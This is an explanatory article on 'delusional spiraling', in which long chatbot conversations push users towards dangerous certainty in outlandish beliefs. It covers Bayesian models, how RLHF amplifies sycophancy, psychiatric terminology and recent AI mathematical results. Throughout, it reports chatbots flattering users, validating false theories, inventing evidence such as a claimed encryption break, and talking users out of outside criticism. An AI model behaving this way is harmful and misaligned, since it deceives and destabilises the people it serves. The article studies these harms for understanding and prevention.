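# Delusional spiraling in chatbot conversations: what the term means and how it differs from ordinary overconfidence

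## What delusional spiraling is, and the background to it

Delusional spiraling is a pattern in which chatbot users "find themselves dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after extended chatbot conversations" (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*). Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which have learned from huge amounts of text how to continue whatever text they receive. In a single episode, called a delusional spiral, a person grows more confident in a false belief over the course of a conversation, and the conversation itself helps cause the increase.

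The confidence has to be high, and "dangerously" implies that the person may act on it. Many people wonder whether the world is a simulation without changing how they live, but Eugene Torres, a New York accountant, became sure enough of something similar to cut ties with his family. How sure a person must be before acting depends on the act, so any cut-off is partly arbitrary. Chandra and colleagues chose 99% for their main simulations.

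The belief also has to be outlandish. Allan Brooks, a recruiter from near Toronto, thought he had found a formula that could take down the internet. Beliefs about conspiracies, chatbots that have become sentient and conversations with divine significance recur in the cases that *DelusionEval* summarises (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026). The definition sets no threshold for outlandishness, so observers will disagree about borderline cases, but it excludes ordinary mistakes, such as leaving a chat wrongly certain of a train time.

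Finally, the conversation has to be long. Brooks spent 300 hours on his over 21 days. Someone who believes a single false answer is mistaken but hasn't spiraled. A spiral takes many turns because each message the person writes shapes the chatbot's reply, which then shapes the person's next message.

### How a chatbot comes to agree with its user

A language model writes a reply roughly a word at a time, estimating at each step what is likely to come next given all the text so far. That text normally includes the whole conversation, with the chatbot's own earlier replies. If a user asks on the fifth day whether a discovery is real, the model is continuing a conversation in which both parties have treated it as real for four days.

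Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, calls chatbots "improv machines" because, like actors, they add to the scene they are in. She was speaking to the New York Times for an August 2025 investigation of the Brooks conversations, which DT Next also published as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. In February 2025, OpenAI had also given ChatGPT memory across chats, so a new conversation could begin with material from old ones.

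In a small experiment, the reporters gave excerpts from the Brooks conversation to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and had each write the next reply. Both replies supported the story much as ChatGPT's had. Yet when Brooks had described the whole theory to Gemini in a fresh chat, Gemini rated the chance that it was true as close to zero. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different prompts and the excerpts ran to fewer than 20 messages, but it suggests that the preceding conversation mattered more than which chatbot was used. Moore and colleagues later found an effect in the same direction under better controls. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave more replies of the kind that encourage delusions when more of the earlier conversation was included.

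Much of a chatbot's flattery comes not from learning to continue text but from a later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the standard version, people compare two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. The developer uses many such choices to build a reward model, a program that scores any reply by how much people would probably like it. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies more often, without letting it drift too far from its earlier behaviour. If the raters even slightly prefer replies that agree with them, the reward model will score such replies higher, and the chatbot will learn to produce more of them.

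How much the lean matters depends on how hard the developer pushes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of the process with a simple rule:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β is the strength of the push, and ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. If a model endorses a user's false claim in 20% of its replies and corrects it in the other 80%, and endorsements score one point higher than corrections, then a β of 1 raises the share of endorsements to about 40%. A β of 2 raises it to about 65%, even though the raters' preference is the same.

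Conversely, training of this simple kind makes false agreement rarer when corrections earn the higher scores. If a model almost never endorses the claim to begin with, training has little to amplify. Human feedback therefore does not have to produce a flattering model, but scores often favoured agreement in the experiments that Shapira and colleagues ran. A public example of the resulting flattery came in April 2025, when OpenAI released a ChatGPT update so fawning that users complained. The company withdrew it within days.

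Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it agrees with and validates the user at the expense of accuracy. Shapira and colleagues use the term only for agreement with a false view that the user has stated or implied. They count a mistake as incompetence if the chatbot would have made it without any hint of the user's opinion. Other researchers also use the term for praise beyond what an idea deserves. This wider sense matters for spirals because a person who repeatedly hears that a vague idea is revolutionary can become badly overconfident in it, even if the idea contains no checkable error.

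Hallucination, a different fault from sycophancy, occurs when a chatbot presents something false as fact, such as a study that does not exist or the result of a calculation it never ran. A made-up citation can continue the text as plausibly as a real one. Hallucinations do not always favour the user, and a chatbot can be sycophantic without saying anything false, by telling people pleasing facts and leaving out unwelcome ones. But the two faults often occur together. Chandra and colleagues note that sycophantic chatbots frequently invent evidence for what the user already thinks. When Brooks asked for proof, ChatGPT falsely reported that it had cracked a standard form of encryption. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) includes both faults, along with users' own vulnerabilities, in its provisional account of how chatbots contribute to delusional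 thinking.

In an invented example of the process, a user writes, "The delays on my train line seem to follow the prime numbers. Is that odd?" The chatbot answers, "You've spotted a hidden order in the rail network, one that trained analysts have missed."

Almost everything in the answer, including the delays and the pattern, came from the user's question. The chatbot turned "seem to follow" into "hidden order" and added an unfounded remark about analysts. To the user, the answer reads as a second opinion from a well-read outsider who shares the hunch. The user's next message may well treat the hidden order as an established fact, and the chatbot will then base its next reply partly on that message.

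*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in real transcripts. Chatbots commonly rephrased and extended something the user had said, then told the user that it had grand implications. One chatbot described a user's idea as "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP."

### Belief as a probability

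Treating belief as a probability makes it easier to say how far a reply like that *should* move someone. A probability of 0 means certainty that a claim is false, 1 means certainty that it is true, and 0.5, or 50%, means the person cannot tell. Odds express the same belief as the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A belief of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, 75% is 3 to 1, and 99% is 99 to 1.

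Bayes' rule gives the correct change in belief when new evidence comes in. In terms of odds it is a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose the train passenger starts out 50% confident that the pattern is real, and the chatbot reports that another day's delays fit the prime numbers. Suppose the chance of a day's delays fitting is 3/5 if the pattern is real and 2/5 if it is not, the values Chandra and colleagues use in their simulations. The likelihood ratio is 3/5 divided by 2/5, or 1.5. The report therefore raises the passenger's odds from 1:1 to 1.5:1, which is a probability of 60%.

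That is a modest and reasonable step, but the odds multiply with each further report. A second report of the same kind, from a separate day, raises the passenger's confidence to 69%. Twelve in a row bring the odds to about 130 to 1, a probability above 99%, even though no single report was strong evidence.

All of this assumes that the chatbot would have reported a poor fit if it had found one. Suppose instead that it reports a good fit every time because the passenger has shown that they like the idea. A favourable report is then certain whether or not the pattern is real, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Twelve such reports should leave the passenger at 50%. A passenger who mistakes them for honest checks will multiply the odds as before and, despite doing the arithmetic correctly, end up above 99%.

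### Where the phrase came from

Concern about chatbots and delusions predates the term "delusional spiraling". Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University Hospital in Denmark, tried ChatGPT after its release in late 2022 and had a "gut feeling" that it could be risky for people prone to delusions, as he recalls in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. He set out the concern in an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in August 2023. There were no verified cases at the time, according to *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025), and Østergaard illustrated the danger with imagined ones, including a person convinced that a foreign intelligence agency was spying through the chatbot.

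In a later editorial, *Chatbots and delusions*, Østergaard says the 2023 concern was speculation but that case reports have since substantiated it. He describes a chatbot that confirms a slightly unusual thought, then the next one, until the user's thinking may "spiral out of control." His argument concerned people already prone to psychosis, a clinical state in which a person's contact with reality is disturbed. The definition in Chandra and colleagues is not limited to such people.

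Newspapers and magazines popularized the word "spiral" in 2025. A New York Times report from June, reprinted as The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), described people whom ChatGPT had drawn into talk of conspiracies and sentient AI, including Torres. By August the same newspaper had used the phrase "delusional spiral" in the headline of its investigation of the Brooks conversations. Monthly views of Østergaard's 2023 editorial also rose from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025, according to Dolan, and users, relatives and journalists had begun writing to him about episodes like those he had imagined.

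By 2026 the phrase was a research term, though researchers used it in somewhat different ways. Chandra and colleagues, writing in February, use it to describe a user's runaway belief. Moore, Mock and colleagues apply it to both the user and the chatbot, whose worrying behaviours reinforce each other over time. Other researchers study the chatbot's side almost by itself. Spiral-Bench, a test used in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026), pairs a chatbot with a simulated user who is curious and suggestible, and measures how far the chatbot contributes to a spiral. Because no human belief changes in such a test, its results show what a chatbot is inclined to write but not whether a real person would believe it.

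"Delusional spiraling" describes a course of events and is not a diagnosis, so a doctor who learns that a patient has been through a delusional spiral still has to find out whether the patient is ill. Many writers, including Chandra and colleagues, call the same events "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis either. Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) reports that the psychiatrist John Torous and two co-authors consider that term a media label covering several distinct phenomena.

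## How delusional spiraling differs from ordinary overconfidence

Psychologists use "overconfidence" to mean the everyday fault of being surer than one's accuracy warrants, whatever the belief is about. Most overconfident people are not in a delusional spiral. Psychologists usually study overconfidence with quizzes, because they can check people's confidence against the known answers.

### How psychologists measure overconfidence

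Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches the share of their claims that are true. If a well-calibrated person makes 100 claims and is 90% confident of each, about 90 will be true. If only 70 are true, the person is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

A single claim can't show whether someone is overconfident. A perfectly calibrated person who is 90% sure of each of a hundred claims still gets about 10 wrong, and feels as sure of those as of the rest. Calibration therefore describes many judgments taken together, whereas a delusional spiral concerns one belief over time.

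Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that researchers had been using "overconfidence" for three different things. (Don Moore, a psychologist of judgment, is not the Moore of the chat-log research.) Students *overestimate* their performance if they think they answered five quiz questions correctly but got only three right. They *overplace* themselves if they think they came top when half the class beat them. *Overprecision* is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. To test for it, researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains a figure such as the length of the Nile. Such ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

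The three forms of overconfidence often don't occur together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores yet think they did worse than everyone else. In one experiment, participants gave themselves, on average, a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. On easy tasks, both errors tend to reverse. Overprecision is more persistent. Some ways of asking the question reduce it, but Moore and Healy report none that reversed it.

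Many experiments measure confidence one question at a time. In 1977 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and how likely they were to be right, from 50% to 100%. Their confidence systematically exceeded their accuracy. When a question has only two options, overestimation and overprecision are the same, because a person who is too sure of the answer also overestimates their chance of getting it right. In the formal model of spiraling, the user also divides their belief between two options.

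A person at the end of a spiral may well be overconfident in all three ways. They are too certain of the theory, they overrate their own chance of success, and if the chatbot has told them they saw what trained experts missed, they probably overrate themselves relative to others too. So it is hard to tell a spiral from ordinary overconfidence by the end state alone.

Irrationality does not distinguish delusional spiraling from ordinary overconfidence. Moore and Healy argue that sensible reasoning can produce overestimation. For example, a student might expect to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, find it unexpectedly hard and leave with a gut feeling of having scored 1. Because gut feelings are unreliable, a reasonable guess lies somewhere in between, perhaps at 3. If the true score is 1, the student has overestimated it without reasoning badly. Similarly, Chandra and colleagues find that even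 an ideal reasoner can fall into a delusional spiral in their model.

### The formal definition and its gaps

In that model, a user and a chatbot exchange messages about a fact, H, that has two possible values. The truth is H = 1, so H = 0 is the false hypothesis. Write p(t) for the probability that the user gives to the false hypothesis at round t of the conversation. Chandra and colleagues then define two events:

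delusional spiral: p(t) increases with t

catastrophic delusional spiral: p(t) ≥ 1 − ε for some t < T

T is the number of rounds in the conversation, and ε (epsilon) is the small doubt the user still has. In the main simulations, T is 100 and ε is 1%, so the user has 100 rounds to reach the 99% threshold. A user who reaches it might, for instance, cancel a vaccination appointment.

A user whose confidence has climbed only to 77% is in a spiral that is not yet catastrophic. Confidence in the simulations often fluctuates, but the second definition requires it to cross the threshold only once. A user who reaches 99% in round 40 and falls back to 20% by round 60 has had a catastrophic spiral, and so has a user who reaches 99% and stays there.

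The formula doesn't account for how outlandish a belief is. H could be whether the local library opens on Mondays. If a user half remembers that it does and a chatbot keeps agreeing, the user can become more than 99% confident after a dozen replies, just as the train passenger did. If the library is in fact closed on Mondays, this counts as a catastrophic delusional spiral under the model. Even the running example in Chandra and colleagues, the belief that vaccines are dangerous, is one that many people hold without a chatbot's help.

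The model also leaves out harm, except in the choice of threshold, and nothing in it depends on whether the user takes any action. Because the formula uses the level of confidence rather than the size of the rise, someone who goes from 98.9% to 99% counts as having spiraled catastrophically, while someone who goes from 1% to 98% does not.

Psychiatrists define delusions partly by resistance to evidence, but the simulated user doesn't resist evidence. Even if misinformation had made them 99% confident in a false belief, one piece of evidence that was 99 times more likely if the belief were false would bring them back to 50%, provided they trusted it.

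The definition doesn't mention sycophancy. An impartial chatbot that picks true facts at random will occasionally produce a misleading run of them, and if the user becomes certain of something false as a result, that counts as a spiral. The researchers left sycophancy out of the definition so that they could test whether it causes spirals.

Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that they study only belief and leave out other common signs, such as spending excessive time with the chatbot and withdrawing from other people. That is reasonable for a simulation, but the formula alone is not enough to tell a spiral from an ordinary mistake in a real person.

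### The contrast, feature by feature

| Feature | Ordinary overconfidence | Delusional spiral |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Anything, often mundane: a quiz score, a deadline, a share price | Usually something momentous: a historic discovery, a sentient chatbot, a divine mission |
| Starting confidence | Often too high from the outset | Often no more than a hunch or a question |
| Movement over time | May stay level for years, or fall as results come in | Climbs during a long conversation |
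| Source of apparent support | Memory, past luck, a misjudged skill | Replies that depend on what the person has just written |
| Response to counter-evidence | Varies, but results arrive whether or not the person likes them | The person may take the objection to the chatbot and come back reassured |
| What the person does | Trades too often, prepares too little | May leave work, cut off relatives or try to alert the world |

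These are tendencies, and few real cases will match every entry in a column. The conversations can also start with ordinary topics. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, one user began by asking for career advice. The conversation drifted towards spiritual life and romance, and the user was soon planning a wedding with a character that the chatbot was playing. Another user moved from discussing science fiction to believing that they had supernatural powers and that others were watching them.

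The fourth row matters most because it explains much of the rest. However certain a quiz taker is about what absinthe is, looking it up will give the same answer. But a sycophantic chatbot's answer changes with the person's opinion, so the person can't rely on it to discover a mistake.

Delusional spiraling can continue even when people have doubts. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), a guide by the LessWrong author eggsyntax, lists signs that a chatbot has misled someone about a discovery. One is that the chatbot has told them their skepticism shows the breakthrough is valid. The guide recommends getting a critical assessment from a different chatbot in a fresh account, and warns against showing it to the first chatbot, which may well persuade them to dismiss it. Suspicion of the chatbot isn't a reliable defence either. According to Chandra and colleagues,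 Torres and Brooks both continued to spiral after they came to suspect flattery.

Three imagined people show how the features combine. The first is an investor who buys and sells shares every week because she thinks she can spot winners. She is overconfident, and nothing about her case resembles a spiral. She is probably losing money on her trades. Collins notes in *Overconfidence* that studies consistently find that people who trade more do worse, because their returns aren't high enough to cover the extra transaction costs. She may ignore her account statements for years, but her belief in her talent doesn't raise the balance.

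The second person is 60% sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia. He says so to a chatbot, which agrees, and after a few more messages he is 80% sure. Then he looks it up, finds that the capital is Canberra, and drops the idea. This fits the formula for a (non-catastrophic) delusional spiral because his confidence in a false belief rose during a conversation that reinforced it. Few people would call it one, though, because the belief was mundane, the conversation was short, and he gave the belief up at the first contrary fact.

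The third person asks a chatbot about a pattern in the prime numbers. Three weeks later, she resigns from her job to announce a theory that unites the primes with gravity. The chatbot praised every version of the theory. When the physicists she wrote to didn't answer, it told her that experts often resist new ideas. Her case matches the right-hand column of the table in every row.

Some cases fall in between. Suppose the investor asks a chatbot about one company every night, gets an encouraging answer each time, and after a month puts her savings into it. Her belief that the share will rise is as ordinary as before, but her certainty has grown the same way the third person's did. The same pattern can occur without a chatbot. Chandra and colleagues suggest that yes-men can have a similar effect on the rich and powerful, and cite King Lear. They also mention co-rumination, in which two adolescents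 keep validating each other's negative thoughts and become more anxious and depressed.

Delusional spiraling differs from ordinary overconfidence by degree in confidence, harm and outlandishness, but the difference in the source of support is closer to one of kind. An overconfident person usually misjudges evidence that would have existed anyway, while a person in a spiral receives "evidence" that exists only because they already leaned towards the belief. Even this difference has degrees, since a chatbot may flatter in one reply out of ten or in nearly all of them. But because it lies in how the belief gained support, an investigator could not tell the two apart from a questionnaire filled in at a single point in time. They would need the conversation, or at least some record of how the person's confidence grew.

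### Whether "outlandish" still works as a test

Content has proved the least stable feature in the table. When Brooks believed in 2025 that he and ChatGPT had made a mathematical breakthrough, no chatbot had yet made one. In January 2026 an AI system called Aristotle solved Erdős Problem #728, one of the many questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), this was the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI had solved autonomously and for which nobody could find an earlier solution. That problem was minor, but eight months later OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to a famous one, a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents working together had found the proof in 88 hours.

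In November the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted three more results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The last was a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had generated the proof with one of the company's internal models.

Those were specialists with unreleased models, but Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur with no advanced mathematical training, solved a 60-year-old Erdős problem with ChatGPT, as Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reported. The problem, #1196, concerns sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. A later research paper, *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), records that the first proof of its opening theorem came from an autonomous run of GPT-5.4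 Pro. Its human authors reviewed the AI-generated arguments and wrote the final versions.

Price's case was nearly the opposite of a delusional spiral, although the story of an untrained young man making a historic discovery with a chatbot sounds like one. He used a single prompt, so there was no long conversation to raise his confidence, and heise's *Creative solution* reports that he didn't know which problem he had solved. Mathematicians with no stake in pleasing him established that the proof worked.

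The real successes also tend to be solutions to problems that someone else had already posed. OpenAI's agents worked from the official wording of the Navier–Stokes problem, and Price's prompt concerned a problem on a public list. The doubtful breakthroughs that eggsyntax describes are often vaguer, with ideas from several fields, invented terminology and words such as "recursive", "fractal" and "quantum". Some claims therefore still look outlandish, but now more because of how they are put together than because a chatbot is supposed to have made a discovery.

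Calling a claim outlandish roughly means that it was very improbable before anyone looked at the details. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 1,000 amateurs who report a breakthrough with a chatbot really has one, and that an expert reviewer approves 90% of the real breakthroughs and 1% of the false ones. Approval then multiplies the odds that a breakthrough is real by 90, but this raises the probability only from 0.1% to about 8%. If better chatbots bring the share of real breakthroughs up to one in 20, the same approval raises the probability from 5% to about 83%. In general, as AI improves, a given check justifies more confidence, and judgments made in 2025 about which claims are outlandish go out of date.

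The chatbot's praise doesn't support the claim in either case if the chatbot would have praised it whether or not it was true. A better criterion seems to be whether the claim has passed an independent test, one that it could have failed and that was run by someone or something whose answer doesn't depend on what the person hopes. In September 2025, eggsyntax thought that many more people had been fooled than had made real breakthroughs, but still warned against dismissing an idea just because a chatbot had helped with it.

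Mathematics now has an unusually strong check of this kind. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof, and it rejects a faulty step regardless of who wrote it or how much a chatbot praised it. Translating OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof into Lean and verifying it took 17 hours. The Riemann proof exists only in Lean and is so enormous that Tao expected mathematicians to need some time to work out its strategy, but Lean can verify the proof before they do. Being unable to explain a discovery is therefore not, by itself, a sign of delusion.

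Even when Lean accepts a proof, people must confirm that the statement in the file is the one mathematicians meant to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) points out. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) makes the same point about weakened versions of a problem, whose proofs don't settle the original. The public list's wording of Problem #728 was vague at first, and it was unclear what Erdős had intended. A chatbot user could therefore have a file that passes every check in Lean and still be wrong about what it proves.

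A correct proof may also not be new. Erdős Problem #397, which AI appeared to have solved, turned out to match a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). This is fairly common. *From Solvers to Research* describes a community register with about 60 entries in which AI worked with little human help and nobody has found a comparable earlier result, and about 25 in which someone later found one. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of papers that report using AI to solve open problems, warns that some of the solutions may yet turn out to contain errors or overlap with earlier work. A person who announces a new discovery is claiming at least that it is true and that it is new, and these claims need to be checked separately.

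Human experts can supply both. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) describes one case. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős about distances between points, and nine mathematicians published a companion paper the same day. The companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), confirms that the AI's original proof was valid and describes how people then improved it. But few amateurs have access to experts like these. An amateur with a real result may get no reply, just like one with a false result, and so can't tell from the silence whether the result is right.

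Checking is more limited outside mathematics and science. Beliefs that a chatbot is sentient or that the user has a divine mission are common in spirals, and no proof assistant can test them. An observer has to consider how plausible the belief is and how it arose. The warning sign is more confidence than the checking justifies, especially if the person treats the chatbot's agreement as a check. A lack of testing alone does not show that anything is wrong, because every researcher works on untested ideas.

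This criterion also covers a case that the formal definition of a delusional spiral excludes because the user's belief is true. A sycophantic chatbot can make a user 99% certain of a true claim through the same process that produces certainty in a false one. Until someone checks the claim, this user has had the same kind of conversation as a user who is wrong, and has equally poor grounds for certainty.

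## Clinical delusion, "AI psychosis" and the competing names

A person can go through a delusional spiral without having a delusion in the psychiatric sense, because the formal definition of a spiral requires only growing confidence in something false. The DSM-5, the diagnostic manual of the American Psychiatric Association, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence." Much of the argument over what to call these cases is about whether the people involved have delusions in this sense, or psychosis more broadly.

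### What counts as a delusion

The psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers described delusions by three outward marks: the patient is certain, nobody can correct the belief, and its content is impossible. Psychiatrists still rely on these marks, but Nielsen and Osler point out in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) that a delusion can lack any of them. In a standard kind of example, a man is sure that his wife is unfaithful because of how she folded a napkin. He may well be deluded even if she is having an affair, because his conviction has nothing to do with the affair. Moore and colleagues also note that patients differ widely in how firmly they hold a delusion, how much it affects what they do and how much it distresses them.

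The marks also fit beliefs that few psychiatrists would call delusions. Many religious believers and conspiracy theorists are certain, unmoved by argument and convinced of things others think impossible. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, cites two further conditions from the DSM that help to exclude such beliefs. Others in the person's culture typically don't share the delusion, and it impairs the person's life, for instance at work.

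The cultural condition is hard to apply to chatbot users. In surveys that Peters cites, most participants said that ChatGPT was conscious, so a user who believes this is not unusual. People with stranger beliefs can also find others who share them. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) describes online "spiral" networks, estimated to have thousands of members, who treat chatbot output about consciousness and spiritual awakening as revelation. It is unclear whether such networks count as a culture.

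Psychiatrists use the term "overvalued idea" for a belief that takes over someone's life but is less fixed than a delusion. The belief usually makes sense given the person's history, and they pursue it passionately, but if pressed they can admit that it might be wrong. An amateur who has spent ten years of evenings on one theorem may have an overvalued idea. Many people in spirals probably have something close to one. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* mentions a "subclinical zone" in which users become preoccupied with ideas they have developed with a chatbot, often with a feeling of discovery.

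Doctors also look for insight, a patient's ability to recognise that something is wrong with their own view or experience. Someone with an anxiety disorder often knows that their worry is a symptom, but a person with psychosis typically can't see why others find their belief absurd.

Psychosis is more than a false belief. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* explains that the word normally covers a group of serious symptoms, including delusions, hallucinations and disorganised thoughts. Yet according to Nielsen and Osler, neither the DSM-5 nor the World Health Organization's ICD-11 really defines it. A 1980 edition of the DSM explained "psychotic" as "gross impairment in reality testing", meaning roughly that the person mistakes their own imaginings for the outside world. Nielsen and Osler object that this makes psychosis sound all-or-nothing. On their account, the person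 loses the unspoken sense of living in the same world as everyone else and gets stuck in a private view of it. They argue that psychiatrists should be concerned only if the person is also suffering or no longer functioning.

### Whether a belief that collapses was ever a delusion

Brooks gave up his formula after three weeks, when Gemini rejected it. He probably never had a delusion in the DSM-5 sense.

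Whether a belief is fixed depends on how the person would respond to good evidence against it, not on how long or how strongly they have held it. In a spiral, such evidence may never reach them. For most of those three weeks, Brooks was consulting a chatbot that agreed with him. He gave up the belief when a source he trusted contradicted it.

Peters offers a finer scale for the beliefs of people who say that chatbots are conscious, and it works for supposed discoveries too. The mildest level is an unbiased belief, which is reasonable given what the user knows and which the user revises when better evidence comes. A user with a biased belief explains contrary evidence away, but only as long as they can justify this to themselves. A non-bizarre delusion could conceivably be true, but hardly any evidence will shift it and it damages the person's life. A bizarre delusion has fantastical content,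 such as a chatbot that knows everything and will bring salvation. Brooks's belief looks like an extreme case of biased belief.

Quick recovery doesn't rule out psychosis. In acute and transient psychotic disorder, delusions come on suddenly and last days or weeks, and patients recover well. Nielsen and Osler suspect that many of the reported chatbot cases are of this kind, but they present this as a hypothesis for others to check. How a belief ended is more informative than how quickly it ended. A belief that the person gave up because a test failed was open to evidence, while one that faded with sleep, medication or time may not have been.

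Olisaeloka and colleagues include the Brooks case in their account of AI psychosis, and they list anxiety, paranoia, insomnia and anorexia in addition to the belief. A psychiatrist would have to weigh all of these together, preferably by examining the person during the episode.

A harder case is the person who takes every objection to the chatbot and comes back reassured. No evidence changes their mind while the chats continue, but an ordinary talk with a friend might if they stopped using the chatbot. The DSM-5 definition doesn't specify whether a belief counts as fixed if it holds only while the person has a chatbot to consult.

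### Names for a condition

"AI psychosis" is the most popular name and the least precise. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) define it as the onset or worsening of "adverse psychological/psychiatric symptoms" after intense or prolonged interaction with generative AI. Nielsen and Osler object that the symptoms don't have to be psychotic: someone with an anxiety disorder who worries more and sleeps worse after weeks of chatbot use would meet this definition without losing touch with reality. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that "LLM-induced psychological destabilisation" may be more precise, but say they kept the popular term for simplicity.

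Their description of how a case develops is much closer to a delusional spiral than their definition is. A user starts with some everyday task and comes to trust the chatbot. They try out odd ideas on it and look for validation. As they grow more convinced, they withdraw from other people and treat the chatbot as their only confidant. Finally they ask it, openly or indirectly, for help acting on their beliefs.

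Other researchers use the term more narrowly. Olisaeloka and colleagues define AI psychosis as delusional beliefs that appear or intensify in association with sustained chatbot use. In *Chatbot psychosis*, Kumari and Otermans (2026) likewise apply their preferred name to new or worsening delusions. But Olisaeloka and colleagues acknowledge that accounts of these cases mention hallucinations and disordered thought far less often than delusions, which is a good reason to avoid the word "psychosis". *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*, a post to a linguistics mailing list, quotes a September 2025 WIRED article in which James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at King's College London, called the term "a misnomer". He preferred "AI delusional disorder", which describes the symptom more accurately but still implies a distinct disorder.

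John Torous complained to the Harvard Gazette that people now say "AI psychosis" whenever AI is involved at all. He and his co-authors would rather ask what part the chatbot played. They distinguish four roles:

- As a **catalyst**, it sets off psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of them. Torous thinks this is very rare, and hard to prove from press reports.
- As an **amplifier**, it makes an existing illness worse. His example is a patient who has been managing well until a make-believe romance with a chatbot keeps them up all night and away from other people.
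- As a **co-author**, it helps to develop a story that encourages the person to do something dangerous.
- As an **object**, it is what the delusion is about.

The chatbot's role matters for treatment. Torous describes a person who is developing schizophrenia and comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. The chatbot is the object of the delusion, and taking it away would probably not stop the schizophrenia. If the chatbot had been the catalyst, there would be more reason to hope that stopping its use would help.

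"AI-associated delusions" is a more careful name than "AI psychosis" because it refers to a single symptom and doesn't claim that AI caused it. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) use the term in *Delusions by design?* for cases in which conversations with AI appear to amplify psychotic thinking. Drawing mainly on press and case reports, they conclude that chatbots reinforce delusions, but that the evidence so far doesn't show that chatbots trigger schizophrenia in people who didn't already have it.

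Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, give the name a stricter definition. The belief must be false and persistent, and the person must have built it with the AI over sustained interaction. This definition excludes emotional harm in general and people who merely trust a chatbot too much because it seems human. It would presumably also exclude someone who has never used ChatGPT but believes it is watching them, since no conversation helped to build that belief.

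In their study of chat logs, Moore and colleagues chose the term "AI delusions" over "AI psychosis" because it is broader and refers to a symptom, whereas "psychosis" suggests a diagnosis. That suits research based on logs, since a transcript can show someone claiming to be a prophet, but not whether they are also hearing voices or would still make the claim a week later. For the same reason, "delusion" in such research shouldn't be taken as a clinical finding about each participant.

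### Names for a process

The remaining names describe how a conversation changes someone. In a 2026 paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, which Nielsen and Osler quote, Morrin's group describes "epistemic drift", a "progressive weakening of confidence in shared reality or accepted knowledge structures." A user might come to trust the chatbot over outside sources, or feel that mainstream knowledge is irrelevant compared with what they have worked out with the chatbot. They may not have a delusion yet. Morrin's group places drift after a person first gets involved with a chatbot and before they act on the resulting beliefs.

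"Technological folie à deux" is the name that Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, give to a feedback loop between user and chatbot. Folie à deux, French for "madness of two", is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. Dohnány and colleagues illustrate the loop with someone whose team went to lunch without them and who wonders whether the others meant to leave them out. It would run roughly like this:

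1. The user tells the chatbot about the suspicion, still half doubting it.
2. The chatbot treats the suspicion as reasonable.
3. The user takes the reply as confident confirmation from someone well informed and sympathetic. They become surer of the suspicion, and also surer that the chatbot understands them.
4. They state the suspicion more firmly in the next message, which pushes later replies further in the same direction.
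5. As the user grows attached to the chatbot, they may see less of other people and have fewer chances to hear a harmless explanation.

Dohnány and colleagues call the process "bidirectional belief amplification" because the user and the chatbot influence each other. When they simulated it with language models playing both parts, paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. They use "belief" as shorthand for a chatbot's ability to play a character who has beliefs, without strongly claiming that the chatbot has any itself. They expect the process to affect many kinds of people, but think it is more dangerous for those who are isolated or who jump to conclusions from little evidence, as is common in psychosis.

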